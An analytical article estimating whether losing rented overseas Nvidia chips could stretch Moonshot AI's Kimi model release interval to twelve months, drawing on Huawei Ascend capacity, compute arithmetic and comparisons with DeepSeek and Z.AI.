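Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips in 16 racks, and each chip can send 0.4 terabytes per second to the others. Nvidia's Blackwell rack joins 72 chips, but each can send 0.9 terabytes per second. In both systems, all the chips can communicate at full speed at the same time. Data leaving an Nvidia rack travels at about a ninth of the speed it does inside, so software is designed to keep the heaviest traffic within the rack.

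The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips at a nominal 1 terabyte per second. At this size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed path. The system groups 64 chips into a rack, 16 racks into a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods into the full system. Chips in the same rack have the fastest connections, while data for distant chips must cross shared links that can become congested.

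This layout could suit a model like K3, whose 896 experts can be spread over many chips so that each holds only a few. Performance would depend on how well the software keeps related work close together. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but notes that the company has not published the measurements needed to judge the SuperPoD's real performance.

In theory, one SuperPoD would be enough for a large training run. It could train a model of K3's size on 15.5 trillion tokens in about three months, assuming that its 8,192 chips are 950DTs that each perform 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and that training achieves 30% of this speed. The chips would cost roughly $160 million at Epoch AI's assumed price and make up less than 3% of the year's 950DT production. China could therefore supply the hardware for one large run, but Moonshot would still have to get it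 and make it work.

### Moving the software

AI developers usually write their models in a general framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the work into basic operations. For each operation, the chip runs a small program called a kernel. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, has a huge collection of fast, well-tested kernels. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature.

Standard operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers already have Ascend kernels. Moonshot also uses unusual components, such as Kimi Delta Attention and its own version of the Muon optimiser. If K4 keeps these, engineers would have to write or adapt fast Ascend kernels for them. They would also have to divide the model among the chips differently, since a layout designed for racks of 72 chips may work badly on a system of 8,192.

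Huawei's Ascend chips could run K3 almost as soon as Moonshot published the weights, but training a model on them is harder. Inference only needs kernels that calculate the model's output, while training also needs kernels that work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. Small rounding differences that don't visibly affect a single answer can also build up over a long training run and make it unstable. Before committing thousands of chips to K4, Moonshot would probably train smaller models on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and check that their errors fall at the same rate.

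Inference speed depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cited measurements of the same Nvidia rack running two inference programs, one of which produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and the other 9,228. Both programs were for mature hardware, and a first attempt at writing one for unfamiliar chips could waste a large part of their theoretical speed.

The move mostly requires engineers' time, plus computing power for testing. Moonshot has not published an estimate of either. Huawei has made the work somewhat easier. It has opened much of CANN's code to outside developers and built support for CUDA's style of programming into the 950, and it is connecting Ascend chips to common tools such as PyTorch.

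### What happened when others tried

DeepSeek is the best-known developer to have attempted this. Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with engineers sent by Huawei, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek was one of the most capable developers in China at getting performance out of its hardware, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the failure. The attempt came before the release of the 950, which may avoid some of the problems.

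Huawei has had more success with its own models. In 2025 its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They achieved about 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. This shows that Ascend chips can train a large language model, but Huawei designed the model to suit the hardware and had ready access to the people who built the chips and the software.

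Z.AI, the other developer in Reuters' story about delays, said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Huawei hardware. GLM-Image is an image generator a tiny fraction of K3's size, so training it was a much easier test of the hardware.

Moonshot's position is closer to DeepSeek's than to Huawei's, because it has built its models on Nvidia hardware and would have to move a design that is probably already well advanced. K3 also has nearly four times as many parameters as Pangu Ultra MoE, and Moonshot reportedly wants K4 to be larger still. It might do better to start by using Ascend chips for some of the later training or for smaller experiments, where a failed run wastes days rather than months.

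The easiest way for Moonshot to benefit from Chinese chips is to use them for inference, which would free its Nvidia chips for training. K3 already runs on Chinese chips. A copy of the model at two bytes per parameter would fit on about 39 of Huawei's 950DTs, or about 44 of its 950PRs, which have less memory. China is making far more 950PRs than any other version. By Epoch AI's estimates, the 950DT and Nvidia's B300 offer about the same memory speed per dollar, so the Huawei chip is much more competitive for inference than for training.

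### Nvidia chips already in China

Moonshot has an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips through Alibaba, Reuters reported on 31 July, citing a Bloomberg story based on people familiar with the matter. These chips provide a key part of the computing power behind the Kimi models. Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud.

This is the largest number of chips that anyone has publicly connected with Moonshot, nearly 80 times as many as in the disputed Qingyang documents. But neither the type of chip nor the location is public, and Alibaba has data centres inside and outside China. If the cluster is abroad, the US rule threatens it too. If it is in China, Moonshot would keep a great deal of computing power even after losing everything overseas.

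The type of chip matters almost as much. Under the usual assumptions, 20,000 H800s could train a model of K3's size on 15.5 trillion tokens in about two weeks. The same number of H20s, which each perform only about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, would take about three months. These times assume that the whole cluster is used for training, but Moonshot also has users to serve. According to Ferreira, K3 needs at least 64 H20s to run, so 20,000 of them could hold at most about 300 copies.

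Some Blackwell chips have reached China as well. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's discovery of a GB300 rack in Shanghai, which a company called Shuoyao had pledged as security for the $14 million loan. Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. No reporting connects the rack to Moonshot, and a standard GB300 rack has only 72 GPUs. But its presence in Shanghai supports the view that buyers in China can get Blackwell systems if they accept the price and the legal risk.

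The black-market price had risen steeply even before the rule. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that a B300 rack cost $2.8 million on the black market in early November and that cards Nvidia could legally sell in China were also running short. To assemble thousands of matching chips on the black market, Moonshot would probably have to deal with many small sellers, and it could not count on Nvidia for repairs or support. Smuggled servers are more useful for inference than for training.

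Moonshot might be able to legally buy Nvidia's H200, which the US has considered for export to China case by case since January 2026. The chip would suit training well and run Moonshot's existing software. However, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the company's market share, "In China, we have now dropped to zero". Legal sales must have been very small when he said this, whatever US policy allowed.

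China restricts these purchases too. Ferreira reported that Chinese policy blocks imports of Blackwell chips, and the government wants companies to buy domestic chips. The new US rule makes that policy harder on developers in the short term. If the government is worried about delays at its leading AI companies, it could allow more H200 imports, but that would take customers from the Chinese chipmakers it is trying to support.

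### Whether domestic capacity can fill the gap

Moonshot's forecast depends on the claim that capacity inside China could not replace what it rents abroad. The 8,000 B200s it wanted in Europe are equivalent to about 18,000 H100s, less than 2% of what Huawei and its Chinese rivals together would produce in 2026 on the estimates above. Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, but this supports the claim less than it seems to, because Moonshot does not need to match Nvidia's output.

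Moonshot is competing with every other large Chinese developer for the same chips, and the US rule has made them all search at the same time. ByteDance, for example, can no longer expand freely in places like Norway, and it can outbid Moonshot in China. Much of China's chip output is also suited mainly to inference rather than training. China may therefore have enough chips for one company's training run but not for every company that needs one.

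Huawei's own plans are much more optimistic. It has announced the Atlas 960 SuperCluster, a system with almost a million chips, for 2027. Forrester called this one of Huawei's "dazzling promises". Each of the system's Ascend 960 chips should be about as fast as an H100, so the cluster would have the computing power of nearly a million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about that much computing power in all of 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM. To build such a cluster, Huawei would need far more memory than Epoch AI expects it to have, or would have to leave very few chips for other customers.

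Other experts, cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), said the tighter restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term and giving Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development. The US is reportedly considering further curbs on selling memory chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would worsen the HBM shortage.

The source's claim is therefore plausible for the first half of 2027, because new chips take months to make, moving the training software takes time, and competition for existing chips is intense. It would be much less convincing if Alibaba's 20,000 chips are recent models in Chinese data centres, because Moonshot could then move users elsewhere and train on a cluster it already has. The claim is also less plausible for later years. By 2028, China should have considerably more memory, and its developers will have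 had longer to learn to train on domestic chips.

### Getting more from fewer chips

Moonshot could also reduce the computing power it needs. By Moonshot's own measure, K3 had about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2. Another improvement of that size would let Moonshot reach the same result with 40% of the computation, which would make up for losing 60% of its chips. But the last improvement took a year, and the research used computing power for experiments. Moonshot may also have counted on similar improvements in its original plan for K4, in which case they can't also make up for lost chips.

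Another method is to use numbers with fewer bits. Moonshot has done this before. According to Vultr's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, that model stores its parameters as 4-bit whole numbers. Rounding a finished model so coarsely can damage its answers, so Moonshot simulated the rounding during part of the training to let the model adjust. At four bits each, K3's parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, a quarter of what they need at 16 bits. A copy would then fit on about ten 950DTs, plus some memory for users' conversations.

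Using 4-bit numbers saves a lot in inference but much less in training. Each training correction to a parameter is too small for a 4-bit number to record, so developers keep a more precise copy. They can do much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, which roughly doubles the speed on chips that support it. Using 4 bits could save more but makes errors and unstable runs more likely.

The gain from low-precision arithmetic also depends on the chip. A B300 is about six times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit. For the Ascend 950 the ratio is about four, and the H100 and H800 have no fast 4-bit arithmetic. If Moonshot loses its Blackwell chips, it also loses some of the benefit of low-precision methods. Nvidia claimed in ARY News' *Nvidia servers speed up AI models from China's Moonshoot AI* (2025) that its 72-chip server ran Kimi K2 Thinking ten times better than the previous generation did. Nvidia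 sells the server, and its claim does not necessarily mean that each chip is ten times as fast, but it suggests that chip counts understate what Moonshot would lose.

Finally, Moonshot could have other companies run its models. In August 2026 it was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue from K3, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. If these companies served K3 to their own customers, Moonshot would not be renting the chips, so the chips should not count towards the threshold. Moonshot could earn money from users abroad while keeping its own chips for training. The companies had not agreed on how to split the revenue, who could see the data, or how Moonshot could check the number of tokens used. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, which would make any American cloud company more cautious about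 signing.

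## Would losing overseas computing power double the interval?

Losing every overseas chip would double Moonshot's release interval if about 60% of the computing power it uses for development is abroad and the next model takes as much work as the last one. If Kimi K4 takes twice as much work, a loss of only 20% would be enough. Nobody has published these figures for Moonshot, so these calculations show only that the forecast is possible. The result depends mainly on how much larger K4 is and what kind of Nvidia chips Moonshot can use inside China.

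### A simple model of the interval

Some of the time between two releases depends on chips and some does not:

T = F + W/R

T is the interval in months. F is the time that extra computing power can't shorten, such as choosing a design, writing software and checking the finished model before launch. W is all the computation the new model needs, including experiments and reinforcement learning, and R is the computation available for it each month. The formula is a simplification made for this article. Neither Moonshot nor Reuters has published it, and its inputs are assumptions.

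Suppose F is two months and W/R is four, which gives the usual six-month interval. For the interval to reach twelve months, W/R must grow from four months to ten. If W stays the same, R must therefore fall to 40% of its old level. If K4 needs twice as much computation, W/R is eight months and the interval is ten, even if Moonshot loses no computing power. A 20% loss would then raise W/R to ten months and the interval to twelve.

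The table shows how much of its development computing power Moonshot would have to lose for the interval to reach twelve months.

| Time that chips can't shorten | K4 takes the same work | 1.5 times the work | Twice the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 month | 55% | 32% | 9% |
| 2 months | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 months | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 months | 75% | 63% | 50% |

F is hard to estimate. DIGITIMES attributed K3 to months of work on architecture and training methods, which suggests that F is substantial. But Moonshot works on several models at once. If one team designs K4 while the chips are training K3, the design work doesn't add to the interval, and the top row of the table is the most realistic.

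In the last column, a much larger K4 takes ten months. Moonshot probably expected to release it after six because it planned to have more chips. With twice the work and twice the computing power, the interval stays at six months. If the extra chips never arrive, it becomes ten, even if Moonshot keeps every chip it was already using. The cancelled Indonesian deal would have been part of such an expansion. A long delay to K4 would therefore not prove that Moonshot had lost most of its existing chips.

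The delay also depends on when Moonshot loses the computing power. K3 came out on 16 July 2026, about four months before the US rule took effect and seven months before the February 2027 deadline for existing rentals. Suppose K4 needs eight months of computing, Moonshot started right after the K3 launch, and the two fixed months come at the end. If Moonshot lost 60% of its computing power on 19 November, K4 would take about sixteen months instead of ten. If it lost the 60% on 17 February, seven of the eight months of computing would already be done, and K4 would be delayed by about six weeks. The deadline is therefore a bigger threat to the model after K4 than to K4 itself, unless suppliers leave early.

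R is also only the share of Moonshot's chips that it uses for development. Suppose the company has 100 units of computing power, split evenly between development and users, and loses 30. If it protects its users, development falls from 50 units to 20, the 60% cut that doubles the interval. If it protects development, the interval doesn't change, but Moonshot has only 20 units to serve its customers. When it ran short in July, it chose to turn away new subscribers, but it has a stock market listing to prepare for and may not want to do that again for months.

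Finally, W is partly a choice, because a developer with fewer chips can still release a model on time by making it smaller or training it on less text. The twelve-month forecast makes most sense if Moonshot would rather wait than shrink K4.

### How long the final training run takes

The final run is the easiest part of W to estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so K2 needed 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, 8,000 B200s would finish the run in about five days. The 333 that fit under the US threshold would take about 115 days.

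K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, but Moonshot did not disclose how many tokens it trained the model on, according to Wallstreetcn. The table therefore shows K3 with two assumed token counts, 15.5 trillion, the same as K2, and 30 trillion, roughly the total for K2 and K2.5 combined. The last row is a hypothetical K4 with 50% more active parameters than K3 and 45 trillion tokens.

| Final run | Operations | On 8,000 B200s | On 333 B200s |
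|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 5 days | 115 days |
| K3 with 15.5 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 16 days | 374 days |
| K3 with 30 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 30 days | 724 days |
| Hypothetical K4 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 68 days | 1,630 days |

The 40% figure is probably too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for the main stages of training on H800s, partly because those chips have slower memory and links than the H100. At 25%, all the times in the table would be 1.6 times as long, so training K2 would take eight days on the large cluster and half a year on the small one.

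Some of the lost speed is a deliberate trade-off to save memory. During training, a model of K3's size produces more intermediate results than the chips can easily hold. According to Wallstreetcn, Moonshot's software either keeps each result on the chip, moves it to slower memory, compresses it to 8 bits, or discards it and recalculates it later. Recalculation takes time that the six-operations rule leaves out.

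Wallstreetcn's explainer, which comes from Tencent's technology news service, also estimates that Moonshot had several thousand chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, but probably no large deployment of Blackwell racks. That is hard to reconcile with the White House allegation about GB300s in Thailand, unless Moonshot used only a few of them. On 4,000 H800s at 25% of full speed, K3's final run would take about 113 days with 15.5 trillion tokens and 220 days with 30 trillion. K3 launched 170 days after K2.5. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, it must have started K3's run before K2.5 came out, or had more or faster chips than the explainer estimates.

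The final run is also not very expensive. At the late-October rental price of a B300, which is about as fast as a B200 at 16 bits, K2's final run would cost about $7 million and K3's between $23 million and $45 million. Moonshot has annualised revenue of about $1 billion, so it could pay for a final run several times over. With access to a large cluster, it could complete one in a few weeks. If the final run were all that mattered, losing overseas chips would not add half a year to the interval unless Moonshot had no large cluster left.

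### Everything besides the final run

Most of a developer's research computing goes on other work. Before the final run it tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared three companies:

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
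| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.AI (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.AI, both Chinese developers, come from the documents they published for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final training runs, Denain and Wu divided the number of operations used to train each released model by the speed of an H800 at a realistic utilisation, then multiplied the result by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each period of spending to models released about a quarter later, because companies pay for computing before launch.

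The percentages are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12%, close to Z.AI's. But even if the true percentages are twice as high, final runs would still be a minority of the spending at all three companies.

Moonshot has not published a comparable figure. If its share is similar to Z.AI's, developing a K3-sized model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens would occupy 8,000 B200s for about 127 days, or just over four months, the same as W/R in the simple model. The match is partly luck, because it depends on K3's unknown token count, but it suggests that four months is a sensible order of magnitude. With MiniMax's share the result is 69 days, and with OpenAI's it is 162. These are shares of spending, but companies rent chips by the hour, so they are also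 roughly shares of chip time.

The same calculation shows why the 20,000 Nvidia chips that Moonshot reportedly uses through Alibaba are important. Suppose they are in China and Moonshot could use all of them for development. If they are H800s, the whole programme would take a little under four months, and losing all overseas computing power would barely affect the schedule. If they are H20s, which are much slower at the arithmetic needed for training, it would take about 25 months. The twelve-month forecast lies between these two results. In practice, Moonshot would have to use some of the chips to serve its users, and it would probably use H20s for inference, which suits them better.

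Reinforcement learning takes more chip time than one would expect from its number of operations. The model has to write out long attempts at a task, one token at a time, before the training software can score them, and chips do this inefficiently. Denain and Wu assumed that chips run at only 5% to 20% of their full speed during this work. For K3, Moonshot trained nine specialist models with reinforcement learning before combining them.

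This work is easier to move than the final run. Small experiments don't need thousands of linked chips, and separate clusters can generate attempts at tasks and send back the results. Moonshot could therefore spread much of W over small sites, including foreign ones under the US threshold if their owners accept Chinese customers. The final run would need one large cluster in China, but only for a few weeks. This is the best argument against the forecast, but it assumes that Moonshot could organise dozens of small suppliers without losing much time, which no Chinese developer has publicly shown it can do.

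Companies that trail the leaders might also need fewer experiments, because they can read published research, study how the leading models behave, or simply learn that something is possible. Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.AI doesn't, so they drew no firm conclusion. The idea wouldn't apply neatly to Moonshot anyway, since it designed much of K3's architecture itself and had to test designs that nobody had used at that scale.

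### Z.AI and GLM-5.5

Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, according to two people cited in a Reuters story in The Business Times. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new US rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The delay so far is much shorter than the one Moonshot fears. A launch between January and March would be two to four months late. The delay also began before the rule could have had much effect, since the model was due in the month the rule came into force. Z.AI's experience is therefore better evidence about distillation than about chips.

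In the simple model, distillation reduces W, so losing it raises W. If tighter safeguards raised Moonshot's W by a quarter, the interval would grow from six months to seven with no loss of chips, and losing 50% of its chips would then be enough to extend the interval to twelve months. The two effects multiply, so a developer that faces both can slow down much more than either alone would suggest.

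GLM-5.5 also has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model Z.AI was already using. An increase that large can itself cause delays, for the same reason that a larger K4 could. Reuters' source said the safeguards were only part of the cause of the delay, and the rest could be the difficulty of training such a large model.

On 23 November Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on the existing 750-billion-parameter model. Z.AI claims a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. The release kept the company in the news and gave customers something new while the flagship was late.

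### DeepSeek's longer interval

DeepSeek is a more useful comparison for a year-long wait. It released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and the next generation, V4, well over a year later. In between, it lost time trying to train R2 on Huawei's chips and had to go back to Nvidia's.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses only about a third more computation per token than R1 did. R1 had 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion per token, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion. Moonshot, by contrast, more than tripled its computation per token between K2 and K3 in twelve months. DeepSeek concentrated on reducing the computing resources needed to process long texts.

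DeepSeek stayed close to its competitors despite the long wait. In September 2026 its V4.1 Flash came sixth on LiveBench, a test that scores models' answers to questions, puzzles and tasks, which was the best position for a Chinese model since R1. DeepSeek's record suggests that a company could stay competitive with twelve months between major releases, at least if its researchers are good at saving computation.

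DeepSeek's experience doesn't show what would happen if a company lost most of its chips, because DeepSeek could return to Nvidia hardware when its attempt to use Huawei chips failed. Moonshot may not have that option for K4 if its overseas clusters close and the chips at Alibaba turn out to be the slow kind.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July that limited computing power, rather than a lack of talent, explained most of China's lag behind the US in AI (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Liang has a commercial reason to want more chips, but his company is known for needing few of them, which makes his judgement more convincing.

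### Keeping the rhythm with upgraded models

Moonshot could follow Z.AI's example and release further-trained versions of K3 while K4 is late. It has already been releasing a notable version roughly every three months in 2026. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), which tested Kimi K2.6 in a board game, says the model was announced on 21 April 2026. That was 84 days after K2.5 and 86 days before K3. K3.1 Pro followed K3 after about 103 days.

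The computation required depends on the kind of upgrade. A second full round of training, like the one that turned K2 into K2.5, would take about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations for K3 if it used 15 trillion tokens. The 8,000 B200s would need about fifteen days, and the 333 under the threshold would need nearly a year. Moonshot could run this training on one large domestic cluster but not on scattered small ones.

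Other improvements need much less computing power. *Kimi K2.5* reports that example answers containing only text were enough to teach Moonshot's K2.5 model to reason about images and use tools on them, and that adding human-designed examples with images made it worse at unfamiliar tasks. The likely reason is that earlier training had already linked text and images. This kind of upgrade mostly needs good data and a modest number of chips.

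Moonshot has argued against relying on upgrades. Its technical report on K3 says a developer can improve a model by using more computation before release, on a larger model and more data, or afterwards, on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning for each answer. Open-source developers had concentrated on the second approach while their base models stayed near a trillion parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says Moonshot expected open models to become more alike as a result, and the best closed models to pull further ahead.

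If that is right, Moonshot could release upgrades on a regular schedule and still fall behind its competitors. But Moonshot made this claim in a report introducing the largest open model in the world, so it had a reason to stress the value of size. K3 is also a fairly new base model and has had much less further training than K2 had by the spring of 2026, so there may be easy gains left.

Upgrades also make the forecast harder to check. Reuters counts K2.5 as a major release, although Moonshot built it on K2. If Moonshot released a "K3.5" in January or February 2027, the interval between major releases would look normal even if K4 slipped to July. Comparing the amount of training behind each release, as well as the release dates, would better show whether the loss of chips had an effect.

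### How far Chinese models are behind

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models range from almost nothing to a year and a half, mainly because they measure different things.

The smallest estimate of the gap between the best Chinese and American models comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. In early October 2026 its analyst Robert Lea put the gap at 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). He compared the top Chinese score on LiveBench, 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, with the top American score, 83.4 for an Anthropic model. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called this the smallest gap on record.

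A 3% difference in score can't be converted directly into months. When the best models get most of a test right, the remaining questions are usually the hardest, so a few points can take a long time to gain. The figure also comes from comparing one model from each country on one test, and American companies have released stronger models since October.

K3's results at launch looked similar. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was 2.8 points behind Claude Fable 5, which had been public for about two weeks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a separate test of office work. The paper adds that Moonshot did not price K3 as a cheap substitute. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which suggests the company thought customers would accept K3 as a rival to the American models.

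*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* reports much weaker results for the earlier K2.6. The researchers had models play the board game Risk under time limits, with two copies of Kimi facing two copies of an older American model. Kimi was close to GPT-4.1, competitive with Claude Sonnet 4, and somewhat below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro ten to thirteen months before K2.6, depending on which Gemini launch date one counts. Kimi was far behind the newer Gemini 3.1. The researchers called Kimi's reputation a "benchmark mirage".

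One game is a narrow test, and this one rewarded speed as well as good judgement. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did better in it than newer OpenAI models, so a model's ranking in the game doesn't reliably show how advanced it is. The result still supports the common criticism of benchmark scores that developers can prepare for well-known tests more easily than for unfamiliar tasks.

DeepSeek's Liang said in July that China was six to eighteen months behind. In October, researchers at the company estimated that it was about three to six months behind the best American models, and thought the lag could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The estimates may differ because Liang was describing the whole Chinese industry, or because DeepSeek's September model had changed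 its researchers' view. Neither estimate has a published method.

The DeepSeek researchers' nine-month figure is an estimate of the effect of losing distillation, and The News International does not mention any assumption about chips. The figure is easy to misread because Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, used it in a headline and also blamed export controls and still-maturing Chinese chips there. If Chinese developers lose both distillation and overseas chips, the gap could exceed nine months. The estimate also concerns DeepSeek, whose dependence on overseas chips may be quite different from Moonshot's.

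### What a twelve-month interval would do to the gap

A developer's lag is smallest on the day it launches a model and grows until it launches the next one. Suppose Moonshot is four months behind the leading American models at each launch, and that those models improve steadily. With a six-month interval, its best model is ten months behind just before the next release, and seven months behind on average.

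With twelve months between releases, Moonshot's lag depends on how much each new model improves. If the extra time makes each improvement twice as large, Moonshot is still four months behind at each launch. The lag then grows to sixteen months before the next release, which raises the average from seven months to ten.

If each model brought only the same improvement as before, Moonshot would make six months' worth of progress every twelve months, while the American companies made twelve. It would be ten months behind at its next launch, sixteen at the one after that, and further behind each year. If only one model were late and Moonshot then returned to its old schedule, the lag would rise once, by up to six months, and stay there unless Moonshot caught up.

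A company short of chips would probably fall between these cases. It could not make the jump twice as large, because it would be waiting for computing power rather than using more of it. But its researchers would keep finding more efficient methods, and between major releases, upgrades like K3.1 Pro would shorten its lag. American progress may also not be steady. If it speeds up, a lag of the same number of months means a larger difference in what the models can do.

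Even a good estimate of the gap in months may not be very informative. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divided Chinese capability into a part that comes from Chinese chips, researchers and data, and a part that comes from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks and espionage. They argued that today's gap can't be used to predict how it would change if American companies deliberately slowed down, because part of China's progress depends on American progress.

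That distinction also applies to Moonshot. Rented Blackwell chips abroad are another form of American help, so they contributed to the small gap of October 2026. How quickly the gap widens without them depends on how much of Moonshot's computing power is overseas, which is unknown.

The restrictions may also eventually help China, because they give it an incentive to speed up its own chipmaking, as experts cited by AFP pointed out. According to 金融界's summary, Bloomberg reported in October that China's progress was partly due to researchers' skill at adapting models to domestic hardware, and that this was leading people to question whether export restrictions work at all.

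The argument is stronger for the end of the decade than for 2027. Even with new money and urgency, Huawei can't produce many extra chips before K4 is due, because its chips take about eight months to manufacture and their memory is scarce. But if Chinese developers move their training to domestic hardware, a later US rule would affect them much less, and Chinese chipmakers would earn income from customers who used to rent Nvidia's products abroad.

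The narrowing of the gap from 15% to 3% during 2026 is weaker evidence for this view than it appears, because the US restricted chip exports to China but still allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips elsewhere. The narrowing therefore shows how well Chinese developers did with access to rented chips. The first models they train without that access will not appear until 2027.
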